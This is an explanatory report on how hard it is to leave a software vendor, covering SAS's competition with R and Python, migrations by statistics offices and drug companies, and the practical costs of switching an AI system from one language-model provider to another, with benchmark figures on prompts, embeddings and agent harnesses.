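Measures of use can include free software, though each gives more weight to some kinds of user. Muenchen considers job advertisements the best measure, because employers pay for them. In October 2022 he searched Indeed, the largest American job site, using terms chosen to find data-science jobs. Upton and colleagues cite a count of the software used for articles in *Management Science*, a business research journal. Muenchen also reports two rankings of programming languages, by the magazine IEEE Spectrum and the software company TIOBE.

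| Measure | SAS | R | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-science job advertisements, October 2022 | About 24,000 | About 24,000 | 150,992 |
| Job advertisements for statisticians, October 2022 | 1,040 | 1,012 | Not given |
| *Management Science* articles, 2019–2023 | 13% | 19% | 11% |
| IEEE Spectrum ranking, 2022 | 16th | 8th | 1st |
| TIOBE ranking, July 2023 | 25th | 19th | 1st |

SAS does best in job advertisements. An employer that asks for SAS skills has usually bought SAS already, so the advertisements partly measure how many old systems need maintaining. They may be a weaker guide to what a new organisation would choose. An R vendor's employee, writing on the website SmartData Collective, found that advertisements for R had been rising and those for SAS falling since early 2012. A decade later, Muenchen still found the numbers of advertisements for the two almost equal.

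In research, SAS's position weakened earlier. In Muenchen's counts from Google Scholar, articles that used SPSS peaked in 2009 and those that used SAS peaked around 2010. R grew quickly over the same period, and so did Stata, another paid statistics package. But other packages didn't grow enough to offset the fall, which suggests that some of the decline came from changes in what Google Scholar finds. Muenchen and MacKinnon (2019) also report a 39% drop for SPSS between 2017 and 2018. Real use is unlikely to have changed that fast, because research projects last for years.

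SAS also lost researchers to other paid products. Upton and colleagues describe a study by Christodoulou of research in business, accounting and finance. In 2000, SAS and SPSS were the two leading packages in all three fields. By 2013, SAS had dropped out of the top two in each field, and the leaders were Stata and either SPSS or MATLAB, all paid products. Christodoulou left out R because a single letter is hard to search for, so R may have gained as well.

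Polls of analysts disagree widely about how popular SAS is. A 2013 survey by the software company Lavastorm put R at 35.3%, with SAS close behind. Two years later, a survey of 1,220 people by the consulting firm Rexer Analytics found more than twice as many users of R as of SAS. A survey by O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, ranked SAS 23rd among all tools. Muenchen warns that vendors and enthusiasts circulate links to such surveys and that O'Reilly's readers tend to prefer open-source software. The surveys are therefore believable on which tools are more popular, but not on the exact ratios.

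In a survey of business customers by Gartner, another research firm, over 16% of SAS customers said they were considering dropping the software within one to three years, the highest share for any vendor shown. The results, which appeared in 2014, covered business intelligence (reports and dashboards), where SAS was never especially strong. One commentator pointed out that only about 30 of the 1,500 sites surveyed used SAS for this purpose, which would make 16% about five sites. SAS's total revenue rose in each of the next four years.

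The newest rankings favour free software even more. Slashdot's *Python Stays #1, R Rises in Popularity, Says TIOBE* (2026) reported that in May 2026 R matched its best-ever place in the TIOBE index, eighth, while SAS was about to leave the top 30 for the first time. SPSS had dropped out of the top 100 a month earlier. TIOBE's chief executive, Paul Jansen, told Ticong (2026), in *TIOBE Index for May 2026*, that statistical work was consolidating around Python and R. However, TIOBE counts search results for a language's name followed by the word "programming". A bank that has run the same SAS program every night for twenty years adds almost nothing to that count, yet it still pays for a licence and needs staff who know SAS. IEEE Spectrum's 2024 ranking by job opportunities, which SAS (2024) publicised, put SAS fifth.

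### From "freeware" to an open platform

In January 2009 the New York Times suggested that R's popularity at universities could threaten SAS. Anne Milley, a marketing director at SAS, answered that R served a niche of analysts who wanted free code. SmartData Collective's *R .SAS .NYT. One great discussion* quotes her as saying she was glad that aircraft engine makers were "not using freeware when I get on a jet". SAS's own products contained some free software, according to the same post.

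SAS changed its position within the year. It modified its software to work with programs written in R, and by November its chief technology officer, Keith Collins, was telling the newspaper, "Shame on us for not engaging more with the open-source community." *NYT*, Smith's blog post about that second article, also reports that SAS was taking much more interest in R. Smith worked for REvolution, a competitor that sold R software. SAS had another worry besides R. According to the newspaper, the event that really got its attention was IBM's announcement in July that it would pay $1.2 billion for SPSS.

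In 2016 SAS launched Viya, a platform that customers can run on their own machines or with a cloud provider. Viya Workbench, a newer part of the platform, lets programmers use SAS, Python and R in one place, according to SAS's *2024 Annual Report*. In a statement published by SAS, IDC analyst Chandana Gopal partly credited this kind of openness for SAS's lead in 2017.

Some customers use free software for experiments and SAS for daily operations. In SAS's *Out in the open with analytics*, an analytics manager at Wyndham Destination Network says that, to price holiday rentals, its analysts build and test a forecasting method in free software, then move it to SAS to run every day. The games company Wargaming tried R and Python first, and its early models took three to six months to put into operation. It says that with SAS one person can maintain thousands of similar models, a job that would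 otherwise take 10 to 20 people. SAS chose these examples for a promotional book, so they don't show how common the arrangement is. The book also includes less flattering research, in which the head of analytics technology at a large engineering company complains that negotiating with traditional vendors takes too long and says that choosing the wrong free tool is "not necessarily a disaster".

Opening the platform has two opposite effects on switching costs. A company whose new staff know only Python can keep SAS without retraining them, which removes one reason to leave. But the models those staff write in Python are easier to move to another platform than SAS programs would be. Zhu and Zhou's theory predicts that a vendor with a free rival should make leaving easier if its customers think ahead. SAS's behaviour after 2009 is consistent with that, but it is equally consistent with SAS having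 had no choice, because graduates were arriving with R and Python.

SAS has tried to reach those graduates before they start work. It gives students free access to versions of Viya and Workbench, and more than 450 universities offer its academic programmes.

Much less is known about SAS's prices. SAS says that its Viya Essentials product made it easier for new customers to start in 2025. It also says that a seven-year agreement with the Canadian government, covering 26 departments and agencies, will reduce the government's spending. A rough calculation suggests that the average customer paid less in 2015 than in 2012. In 2012 SAS had revenue of $2.87 billion from more than 60,000 customer sites, or at most about $48,000 per site. In 2015 it had $3.16 billion from 80,000 sites, or $39,500 per site. The strong dollar explains part of the fall. Lower prices could explain the rest, but so could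 many small new customers.

### SAS at fifty

Forbes reports that SAS still sells to most of the hundred largest American companies, including 90% of those in financial services. Viya's sales rose 24% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, and sales of SAS's managed cloud services rose 16% and 22% in the same years. Some of these sales must replace licences for older SAS software, because total revenue has grown much less. Forbes reported that total revenue rose 9% in the latest quarter, but that growth rate must be recent, because five years of it would have raised revenue from $3.0 billion in 2020 to $4.6 billion in 2025.

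SAS's workforce shrank from 14,116 at the end of 2017, according to WRAL TechWire, to 12,170 in 2025. In 2021 SAS announced that it would be ready to go public by 2024, but it is still private. Goodnight told Forbes that he first wants the growth rate and profit margin to total 40%, and they currently total about 20%. Forbes values the founders' combined stakes at $19.8 billion. Bilas and Ingram give an estimate of more than $20 billion from around 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom, when SAS had about a third of its present revenue.

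Most of the competitors Forbes names sell paid products. They include Microsoft, Amazon, Snowflake, Databricks and Palantir, which has taken American government contracts from SAS. In May 2026 Anthropic joined them with a set of products for financial companies.

### Lock-in, a growing market or a different product

If lock-in kept SAS's revenue up, old customers should have stayed while newcomers chose free software. Universities fit this pattern fairly well, since new researchers have few old programs to rewrite. SAS's oldest customers also fit it. Ford Motor Credit has used SAS since 1977, and SAS describes its income as recurring revenue from relationships that have lasted decades. Real revenue fell by a quarter over twelve years, or about 2.4% a year, a slow decline that one would expect if a few locked-in customers left each year.

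But SAS kept winning new customers, which lock-in alone cannot explain. By its own count, SAS added 1,800 customers in 2015 and nearly 3,000 organisations in 2016, long after R and Python had become serious alternatives. New sales grew 12% in 2015, faster than total revenue. Some of the new customers may have employed people who had learned SAS elsewhere, and retraining them would have been a kind of switching cost. But these customers still had a much freer choice than a bank with thirty years of SAS code.

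A growing market helps explain how SAS could lose popularity and still earn more. If a company's share of users halves while the total number of users triples, it ends up with 50% more users. Demand for data analysis grew very quickly, and Muenchen found more job advertisements for nearly every product in 2022 than in 2019. Market growth explains the years up to 2013 well. It explains later years less well, because SAS's revenue fell behind inflation even though the market was still expanding. It also cannot explain why a new customer would pay for SAS when R was free.

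The most convincing reason for those new sales is that SAS offered things R and Python did not. By 2011 it was tailoring its sales pitch, and in some cases its products, to 16 industries. It also sold support and tools for detecting fraud, managing risk and handling large amounts of data. A bank could build a fraud-detection system in Python, but it would have to maintain the system and justify it to regulators by itself. Financial companies and governments, which have the most reason to care about this, provided 54% of SAS's revenue in 2015. Analysts at a company like Wyndham can use both R and SAS, so SAS does not necessarily lose a customer when they adopt R.

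That explanation has limits too. Much of the evidence for it comes from SAS, and other companies sell similar tools and services, some of them built around free software. The slowdown after 2013 came while Python, cloud providers and newer analytics companies were all growing, and SAS's total revenue does not separate business lost to free languages from business lost to paid competitors.

SAS's revenue and customer satisfaction figures cannot separate lock-in from satisfaction within a single contract. Suppose a bank pays SAS $2 million a year. Half of that is for running old programs, which the bank would replace with Python if rewriting them cost nothing. The other half is for a fraud-detection system that it would choose again. Only the first $1 million depends on lock-in, but SAS records $2 million in revenue and one satisfied customer. Organisations that have left SAS provide better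 evidence, because they had to find out what the rewriting would cost.

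## What it cost organisations to leave SAS

An organisation that leaves SAS stops paying for a licence, but it has to replace programs its staff may have been writing for decades and check that the new ones give acceptable results. Several national statistics offices have published detailed accounts of this work, but these include few figures for costs or savings.

### What held customers in place

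SAS programs stop running when the yearly licence lapses, unless the customer has compatible software. According to NC State University's *SAS Licensing Changes*, SAS used to allow 90 days' grace after a licence expired, but now users get a 15-day warning before the software stops working. A customer whose migration runs a month late may therefore have to pay for another year.

The programs also depend on each other. SAS users put repeated steps into macros, short pieces of code that SAS expands into longer programs as it runs. If 200 programs use the same macro, the team has to rebuild that macro first, and a mistake in it affects all 200. Sellors explains in *Production R at ONS* that the UK's Office for National Statistics had so many internal applications that it could not "simply" switch to R. Sellors's consultancy began by studying a few of them in depth.

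Data files did less to keep organisations on SAS. SAS stores data in its own format, but free R packages can read it, and *SAS to R Migration* (Almeida, 2023) shows how to import such files, work on them and export the results.

Staff skills have both discouraged and encouraged leaving SAS. Experienced SAS programmers are slower in a new language at first, but most new recruits know R or Python and have to learn SAS. Jumping Rivers, a consultancy that sells migration services, points out in *Is SAS worth keeping* that the people who can maintain the old system are often the same ones who have to design its replacement. As they retire, staying becomes more expensive, but so does leaving, because fewer people know what the old programs were meant to do.

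Checking the results is difficult because two correct programs can give different answers. SAS rounds 2.5 to 3, while R rounds it to 2, and they use different default methods for some common statistics. Mango Solutions, another consultancy, gives the example in *SAS to R Migration* of a p-value (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) that is 0.051 in SAS and 0.049 in R. Researchers usually treat 0.05 as the threshold for a significant result, so this difference could change a study's conclusion. Mango therefore agrees with its clients on which differences are acceptable before it converts anything.

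Some of this cost would arise with any change of software. SAS acknowledges that customers with "certified or verified systems" find it hard to keep up with new versions, and offers them extended support for old ones.

### Three statistics offices

Thranholm's *Transitioning from SAS to R* describes a fairly easy case. A team of about 14 people at Statistics Denmark produces statistics to order for ministries, municipalities and companies. It handles 250 to 300 requests a year, most taking 15 to 50 hours, and its programs are short and mostly independent of each other. The team had used SAS for 30 years.

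After discussing a move for several years, the team listed its most widely used macros. It rebuilt some in its own R package and replaced others with existing packages. Colleagues who already knew R then used the new tools on real requests for a year, which exposed missing functions before the whole team depended on the tools. Since January 1, 2026, the team has written all new work in R.

The team's productivity fell at first, though Thranholm doesn't quantify the drop. If each of the 14 people works 1,600 hours a year and the team loses a fifth of its output for six months, it would lose about 2,200 hours, or well over a year of one person's work, in addition to the time spent on preparation. R also became slow and crashed on some large datasets that SAS would have handled easily, so the team is now trying packages designed for large datasets.

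The team still runs its old SAS programs and rewrites them only when they become hard to maintain. This avoids a lot of unnecessary work, but the team's move has probably saved little on licences so far, because SAS remains in wide use across Statistics Denmark.

France's statistics office, Insee, went further and completed its exit from SAS in 2025, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025*. It converted programs and data files and retrained staff in R and Python. The work probably took more than two years, since Insee had awarded a contract for R training by July 2023, according to a notice in the EU's procurement journal (TED's *conception et l'animation de sessions de formation au logiciel R* (2023)). Insee expects large financial savings.

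*Qu'apportent les métiers de la data à la statistique publique ?* (2026), by Insee statisticians Galiana and Lefebvre, describes what the office gave up and gained by moving to free software. Its older proprietary tool, presumably SAS, was stable and well understood, but the office depended heavily on it and was limited in its ability to innovate. Free software adapts faster and lets anyone inspect the methods. However, it often offers several packages of uneven quality for the same job, so even after the migration ends, teams have to choose among them and keep checking that their choices still work.

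Statistics Norway is rebuilding all its production processes on a cloud platform called Dapla, where staff work in Python and R. By the end of 2025 it had moved 119 statistics and was working on another 140, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (Statistisk sentralbyrå, 2026). It had 298 active statistics, so it had yet to start on about 40. In October 2025, Python was the main language in 66% of its code collections for statistics and R in 13%, according to Statistisk sentralbyrå's *Funksjonalitet og programmeringsspråk i Metodebiblioteket*. The rest included some SAS.

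The office kept to its publication schedule fairly well during the move. Monthly statistics came out an average of 3.4 weeks after the period they covered, compared with 3.3 weeks the year before, and annual statistics came out slightly sooner. But in *Key findings*, Statistics Norway's review of quality, some divisions report giving analysis a lower priority. They also complain of missing tools, time pressure and dependence on the few people who have mastered the new technology. Many divisions also report better code and more automation. Because the office is changing programming languages and moving to the cloud at the same time, nobody can tell how much of the disruption comes from leaving SAS.

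The team at the Danish office lets old programs run until there is a good reason to replace them, while Norway's Statistisk sentralbyrå wants to finish as quickly as possible because running two systems at once is complex, expensive and risky. Both approaches may be right, because a small team can leave a working program alone at little extra cost, whereas a large office has to maintain its whole old system until the last program has moved.

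### Licence fees, renewals and missing failures

A large company can also leave SAS completely. *A Saga Of Migrating From SAS To R* reports that Texas Instruments took three years to move all its SAS code to free alternatives, including R, and that the savings on software were significant.

A migration away from SPSS provides better figures on labour. Public Health Scotland hired the consultancy Jumping Rivers to convert a set of projects to R. The consultancy says that each project took about five to ten person-days and that the agency was then able to cancel its SPSS licence.

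At an assumed £700 a day, converting one such project would cost £3,500 to £7,000. The Scottish Government (2018) disclosed spending £194,700 on SAS in 2017/18, enough to convert 28 to 56 projects. A department with 50 projects could recover the cost in a year or two, while one with 500 might need nine to 18 years. This rough calculation leaves out training and lost output, and SAS programs may be harder to convert than the Scottish agency's SPSS code.

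Some customers have considered these costs and stayed with SAS. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, justified renewing SAS Viya by saying that no other supplier could provide the software and support without extra costs and risks to the services that rely on it, according to Find Tender's *SAS Viya 4 Software Licence Renewal*. The government's tender website, Find a Tender, also lists an award to SAS under the same title, made without competition, for nearly three years from December 2025. HMRC's reasoning closely fits the usual definition of lock-in. However, a public body has to justify skipping a competition, so it has a reason to emphasise how hard switching would be.

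An organisation can also reduce its use of SAS gradually. In one contract with SAS, worth £288,289, the Scottish Government sought terms that would let it do this, according to *Industry specific software package* on Stotles, a website that tracks public contracts. Such terms can save a customer money as it converts each group of programs, whereas without them it might pay the full fee until it had converted everything. National Records of Scotland, by contrast, renewed SAS because the software is critical to the country's population estimates, according to a notice on Stotles.

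Published accounts almost certainly make leaving look easier than it is. An organisation that gives up on a migration after two years has little reason to present a paper about it, and consultancies choose which clients to write about. Atkinson did promise to cover "current struggles" in *A SAS-to-R success story*, a talk about a biomedical research institute. The institute had written R functions that imitated its own SAS macros, much as the Danish team did. Tender notices help correct this bias, because governments publish their renewals, including those that reflect badly on them.

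### Drug companies and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require companies to analyse clinical trials in SAS, although many people in the pharmaceutical industry believed it did. In May 2015, the FDA stated that it doesn't require any particular statistical software. Companies have to document which software and version they used, and FDA guidance also says the software should be reliable and the company should have records of how it was tested.

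The belief had some basis. The FDA requires trial data in a file format called SAS transport, although SAS published the specification and other programs can write the files. FDA reviewers were also used to seeing SAS code, and companies had large libraries of validated SAS macros. Staying with SAS made commercial sense too. If a new drug earns $1 million a day, a one-month delay costs about $30 million, so even a small chance that a reviewer would struggle with R could outweigh years of licence fees.

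The R Consortium, an industry group that supports the language, set out to reduce this uncertainty. Volunteers from drug companies and the FDA designed a series of trial submissions using public test data, and published the code and documents so others could copy them.

| Pilot | Sent to the FDA | What the volunteers did in R | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2021 | Produced three tables and a survival chart from prepared data | FDA staff ran the code and reproduced the results |
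| 2 | November 2022 | Presented results in an interactive application | FDA staff ran the application and finished their review in September 2023 |
| 3 | August 2023 | Prepared the analysis data as well as the results | FDA staff finished their review in 2024 |

A fourth pilot, which began submissions in 2024, tested ways to package the application so reviewers could run it more easily. A June 2026 update to the guide by Almeida, whose employer sells migration services, cites the pilots as evidence that regulators "have come around".

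The pilots are good evidence that the FDA can receive and run R code, but weaker evidence about the risk to a company, because no drug's approval depended on them and the FDA staff involved knew they were taking part in a test. Novo Nordisk has since described using R in a real submission. The pilots did not convert any company's old macros, but they removed a reason to avoid R for new trials. This matters a great deal because companies can change software between trials.

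### A clone that ran SAS programs

World Programming, a British company, offered customers a way to leave SAS without rewriting their code. Its product, World Programming System (WPS), ran programs written in the SAS language. The company's developers bought licences for a learning edition of SAS, studied how it behaved and, without ever seeing SAS's source code, wrote new software that produced the same results.

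SAS sued World Programming in London in 2009, and the High Court referred the main legal questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In May 2012 that court ruled that the EU's software copyright law doesn't protect what a program does, the programming language it uses or the format of its data files. It also ruled that a licensed user may study how a program behaves to work out the ideas behind it, even if the licence forbids this. The English courts then rejected almost all of SAS's claims, finding only that World Programming had copied parts of SAS's manuals into its own.

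A federal court in North Carolina, however, held that World Programming had broken the terms of its SAS licence, which prohibited reverse engineering, and in 2015 a jury found that it had obtained the SAS software by fraud. The jury awarded SAS $26.4 million, which state law tripled to $79.1 million. An appeals court upheld the award in 2017, but the High Court in London refused to enforce it. The American courts also barred World Programming from selling WPS to new customers for use in the United States until it had paid.

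SAS brought another copyright case against World Programming in Texas. The court dismissed it in 2020 because SAS had not shown which parts of its software copyright protected, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2023. The rulings did not establish that anyone in the United States may copy a programming language.

Under the rulings, a customer in Europe could keep its programs and data files and run them on a rival product. An American customer faced more risk, though none of the rulings took away its right to its own programs. If it had moved to WPS in 2016, it would have depended on a small supplier that owed $79.1 million to its largest competitor.

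The American company Altair bought World Programming in 2021 and now sells the software as Altair SLC. Muenchen says it costs much less than SAS but lacks some of SAS's procedures. Many people still rely on old, basic procedures, he says, so they may not need the missing ones. According to Altair, Ireland's Central Statistics Office replaced its system within 60 days and moved 40 years of SAS programs to the new one. This is the vendor's account, and the 60 days may not include all the testing, but that is still far less time than any of the rewriting projects took.

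A clone lets an organisation leave SAS Institute much more cheaply, but rewriting its SAS programs in another language costs as much as before. The Irish office still has 40 years of SAS programs to maintain and still pays a supplier to run them. It has more choice about when to rewrite them, since its new system also runs R. Clones could also hold down prices for customers who stay with SAS.

### Translating the code automatically

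Software can also translate SAS programs into R or Python, but code that looks equivalent may behave differently. For example, suppose a table lists three people whose ages are 5, 12 and missing, and a program selects everyone under 10. SAS treats a missing number as smaller than any other, so it selects two people. The usual R command selects only the 5-year-old. Neither program reports an error, and in a table with a million rows the difference might go unnoticed.

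Macros cause another problem. They generate code while the program runs, so the commands SAS will carry out may not be clear from the original text alone. Muenchen also advises against translating line by line, since a program that imitates SAS's way of working can be slow and awkward in R. He suggests that organisations that mainly do new research may not need to convert much old code.

Language models can deal with some of these difficulties because they can rewrite a whole program in the normal style of the new language. Vendors make large claims for them. BARC's *SAS to R 2025* (2025), a brochure for a service that combines a conventional code parser with AI agents, advertises more than 500,000 lines translated by fully automated processes, more than 6,000 days of work on migration projects and a 100% recommendation rate. However, the line count does not measure how many of the translated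 programs gave the right results or how long people spent repairing the others, and a buyer needs to know both.

A proper test would run the old and new versions of a sample of real programs, including messy ones, on the same data. It would report the share that matched within a tolerance set in advance, and the hours of human work. SAS migrations suit this kind of test unusually well because the old program supplies the expected answer. An AI agent can also use that answer to correct its own translation, rerunning the new code until the results agree. The organisation needs a working copy of SAS or a clone during this process, so it can't cancel its licence immediately.

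Cheap translation would therefore remove a large part of the cost of leaving, but less of it at organisations like drug companies, where validation takes much of the effort. A translation that matches the old results also reproduces the old program's mistakes. The consultants at Public Health Scotland began each project by finding out what the program was intended to do, which isn't always clear from the old code if the person who wrote it has left.

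## Experiments on moving a system from one language model to another

A team that rewrites a SAS program can check the new results against the old ones. Checking a replacement language model is harder, because two good replies to the same customer can use different words. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint handled this problem when Anthropic was about to retire Claude 3 Haiku.

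Verint's system mainly helps contact-centre staff answer customers' questions, in about 5.3 million chats a month. It sends each question to a model along with relevant documents, and prompts the model to answer only from those documents, use a fixed format that other software can read, and flag questions it can't answer.

Verint tried 11 replacements, comparing most of them on 200 public questions and fewer than 100 of its own. It ruled out OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models early because they couldn't keep to the required format. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until the engineers added some correctly formatted examples to its prompt. Its accuracy was then an estimated 9.8 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Haiku's on Verint's questions and 6.4 points higher on the public ones. Qwen3-32B was also cheaper and faster. Verint chose it as the main replacement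 and used Nova 2 Lite, a closed Amazon model, for work that involves files.

This was an easy case, because the system has one main prompt and takes no actions of its own. An agent, which works through a task by using other software, has more parts that can depend on the model.

### What changes at each layer

Engineers, including Pan, have published several checklists of these parts in *Provider Lock-In Anatomy*, *LLM Vendor Lock-In Is a Spectrum, Not a Binary* and *Data Gravity*. The lists are useful, but their figures for migration effort aren't measurements. For example, Pan says migrations take 20–50% of the original development time but doesn't describe how anyone measured this.

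The table applies such a list to a customer-service system that can also look up orders and issue refunds.

| Layer | What a change of developer involves | Has a common standard removed the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| API format | New address, key and model name | Mostly, for plain text |
| Prompts | New wording or examples, especially for output formats | No |
| Tool calls | A different format for requests such as "look up this order" | Partly |
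| Tests | Rerunning old tests and looking for new kinds of mistake | No, but the company can reuse its questions |
| Fine-tuned versions (models trained further on the company's own examples) | Training the new model from the same examples | No, though standard file formats keep the examples usable |
| Stored embeddings | Nothing, unless the company also changes its embedding model | No |
| Cached prompts | The new provider builds its own cache | No, but there is little to rebuild |
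| Harness | New time limits, error handling and retries | Partly, since many harnesses accept several developers' models |
| Permissions | Legal, privacy and security approval | No |

Even the API format can cause problems once a system does more than exchange text. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports six failures when engineers used a gateway to run a document-reading agent on other developers' models. In one, the gateway turned a PDF into a malformed image, which the new provider rejected. Two others were harder to notice. The gateway discarded the model's reasoning text without any error message in one case, and the agent returned a correctly formatted answer without having used its tools in the other.

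The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a common way to connect to other software, but it doesn't make every model equally good at using it. The underlying request formats for tool calls also differ. According to Pan, OpenAI returns the details of a tool call as text that the customer's program has to decode, while Anthropic returns them already decoded.

Permissions get less attention than prompts, but they can rule out a model before anyone tests it. Verint excluded many candidate models because of possible bias, licence terms, where they would process data, or the cost of hosting them outside the United States. A customer could avoid some of this work by choosing a model from a cloud company it has already approved.

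### How much accuracy a prompt loses

*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the loss from moving a prompt to a new model by comparing the new model's score using that prompt with its score using a prompt tuned for it. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.5% with the prompt tuned for it and 68.7% with the one tuned for GPT-5, a loss of 10.8 points. GPT-5 lost 2.4 points when using the prompt tuned for Llama.

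They then moved prompts from GPT-4o to three other models and tested how much automatic re-tuning helped. Their method tunes prompts for both the old and new models on practice tasks, has a language model describe how the two sets differ, and uses that description to rewrite the prompt for a new task. The table gives simple averages of their results on five programming tests.

| Model | With the GPT-4o prompt | After automatic re-tuning |
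|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | Not applicable |
| o3 | 63.5% | 69.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2% | 42.6% |

Re-tuning added about 5.5 points in each case. For o3, a prompt tuned directly for the model averaged 69.8%, so re-tuning the old prompt recovered nearly all of the loss. But the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Moving from GPT-4o to o3 raised the score by 18 points with the prompt unchanged, while moving to Llama left it slightly lower even after re-tuning.

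GEPA, another automatic tool that Wang and colleagues tested, was less reliable. It cut Llama's average to 22.6%, far below its score with the unchanged prompt.

The effect of lock-in is probably smaller than the 5.5-point gain, because tuning improves most prompts, including those never moved to another model. The GPT-4o prompt was also the default prompt in these tests, so any customer would get part of the gain from careful tuning. The models tested are now old.

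Other experiments test a prompt tuned for one model on another model, and compare it with that model's ordinary, untuned prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged tuned prompts among 11 models on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points, and about 90% of the answers stayed the same. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for another model raised puzzle scores in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered them in 16. A tuned prompt may therefore lose its benefit when moved to another model, but it usually does little harm.

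*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the minimum that one model needed, then tried them on five other models. Most of the prompts still worked, but one written for a Qwen 2.5 model failed on all five.

The experiment closest to the customer-service example is in *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (Lin, Sun and Zhang, 2026). They tested "playbooks", short sets of working rules drawn from an agent's earlier attempts, on simulated airline, retail and telecom support. Averaged over the three industries, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model completed 44.0% of tasks without a playbook and 51.5% with its own. It completed 51.0% with playbooks from a smaller Qwen model and 49.6% with playbooks from a larger one, so most of the benefit carried over.

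All three models came from Alibaba, though, so this comparison doesn't test a change of developer. Lin and colleagues also tried 135 combinations of playbook, model and industry, some of them across developers. Only one effect, a gain of 9.7 points, remained statistically significant after their strictest correction for multiple comparisons. Many of the other gains and losses could be due to chance, so a company would have to test its own case.

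Instructions about what to do seem to move between models more easily than instructions about format. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports this pattern from a test on 128,000 labelled examples, in which automatic translation matched expert-written prompts and cut manual revision by 97%. Similarly, Verint's engineers had to fix Qwen's output format, but when they rewrote the old Claude prompt for Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with automatic tools, no version was clearly better than the original. Verint's test sets were small, so the engineers could have missed a modest improvement.

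### Stored documents and histories

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a document, so that software can find documents with similar meanings. Different embedding models produce incompatible lists. But the embedding model is usually separate from the model that writes replies, so a company can replace Claude with Qwen without rebuilding its document index.

A company that wants a new embedding model can translate its existing embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced a method for this called vec2vec, which needs neither the original documents nor examples of the same text embedded by both models. Its translations reached a similarity of up to 0.96 with the true embeddings, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. In the best case, it matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to the right counterparts. These results don't guarantee that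 a search would return the same documents after translation. A company that still has its documents can process them again with the new model, so translation is mostly useful when the originals are missing.

Records of unfinished work are harder to hand over. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.1 on web-shopping tasks when it worked alone, but 28.7 when it took over from a much weaker model and inherited the full record. With a summary of the record instead, it scored 37.0. The support company could avoid some of this loss by letting the old model finish open cases and giving only new ones to its replacement.

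An agent's long-term notes can also be poor before the new model reads them. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) traced about 80% of the accuracy lost when using stored notes to the stage when the agent wrote them. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style didn't help. Information missing from the notes would have been a problem even without a change of model.

### How much depends on the harness

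A new model may not work well in a company's existing agent harness. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, programming and similar tasks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.6 and Kimi K3 scored 60.0. Kimi scored 69.5 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. On this benchmark, replacing Sol with Kimi in Claude Code would therefore lower the score by 11.6 points, but also switching to OpenCode could recover 9.5 of them.

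Kimi's case was unusually bad. For most models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5 to 9.5 points. This gap exaggerates the benefit of choosing carefully, because each score came from one attempt per task and some harnesses scored well by chance. When Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested it on another, average scores were within 0.14 points of those with a single shared harness, but the share of tasks completed perfectly rose by more than 2.5 points.

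*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the effect of luck by rerunning the same model in the same harness. On 45 hard programming tasks, a rerun changed 13% of the outcomes, and switching harnesses changed the same share. On a larger set of tasks, eight of 12 differences between harnesses were at most 5 points. A few pairings of model and harness did matter. One Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, which didn't let it continue when a long reply was cut off.

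Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the harness. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 23 or 24. DeepSeek's total varied between 20 and 27 across harnesses, so no harness raised it to Opus's level. Liu and Han also cite a benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, in which scores varied by 16.8 points across models in one harness but only 4.9 points across harnesses with one model.

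Some mismatches are much worse. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, and the better model depended on the harness:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | 17.5% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | 11.1% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | 28.6% |

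Most of these scores also come from single runs, but Claude's 27-point fall is too large to dismiss as luck. The run records help explain such gaps. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a model that doesn't set its own can wait forever. GPT-6 Astra usually set one. Kimi often sent incomplete tool requests, and OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake. An engineer can fix these faults but has to find them first. Costs can also change. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored lower.

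Models did not reliably perform best in their own developers' harnesses. Li and colleagues found that Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra did not score highest in OpenAI's Codex on any of them. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which covered 570 cases, found that DeepSeek scored 4.4 points higher in its developer's harness than in a neutral one, but GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its developer's harness. Better performance in closed labs' own harnesses therefore does little to keep customers, though staff may still be reluctant to leave a familiar harness.

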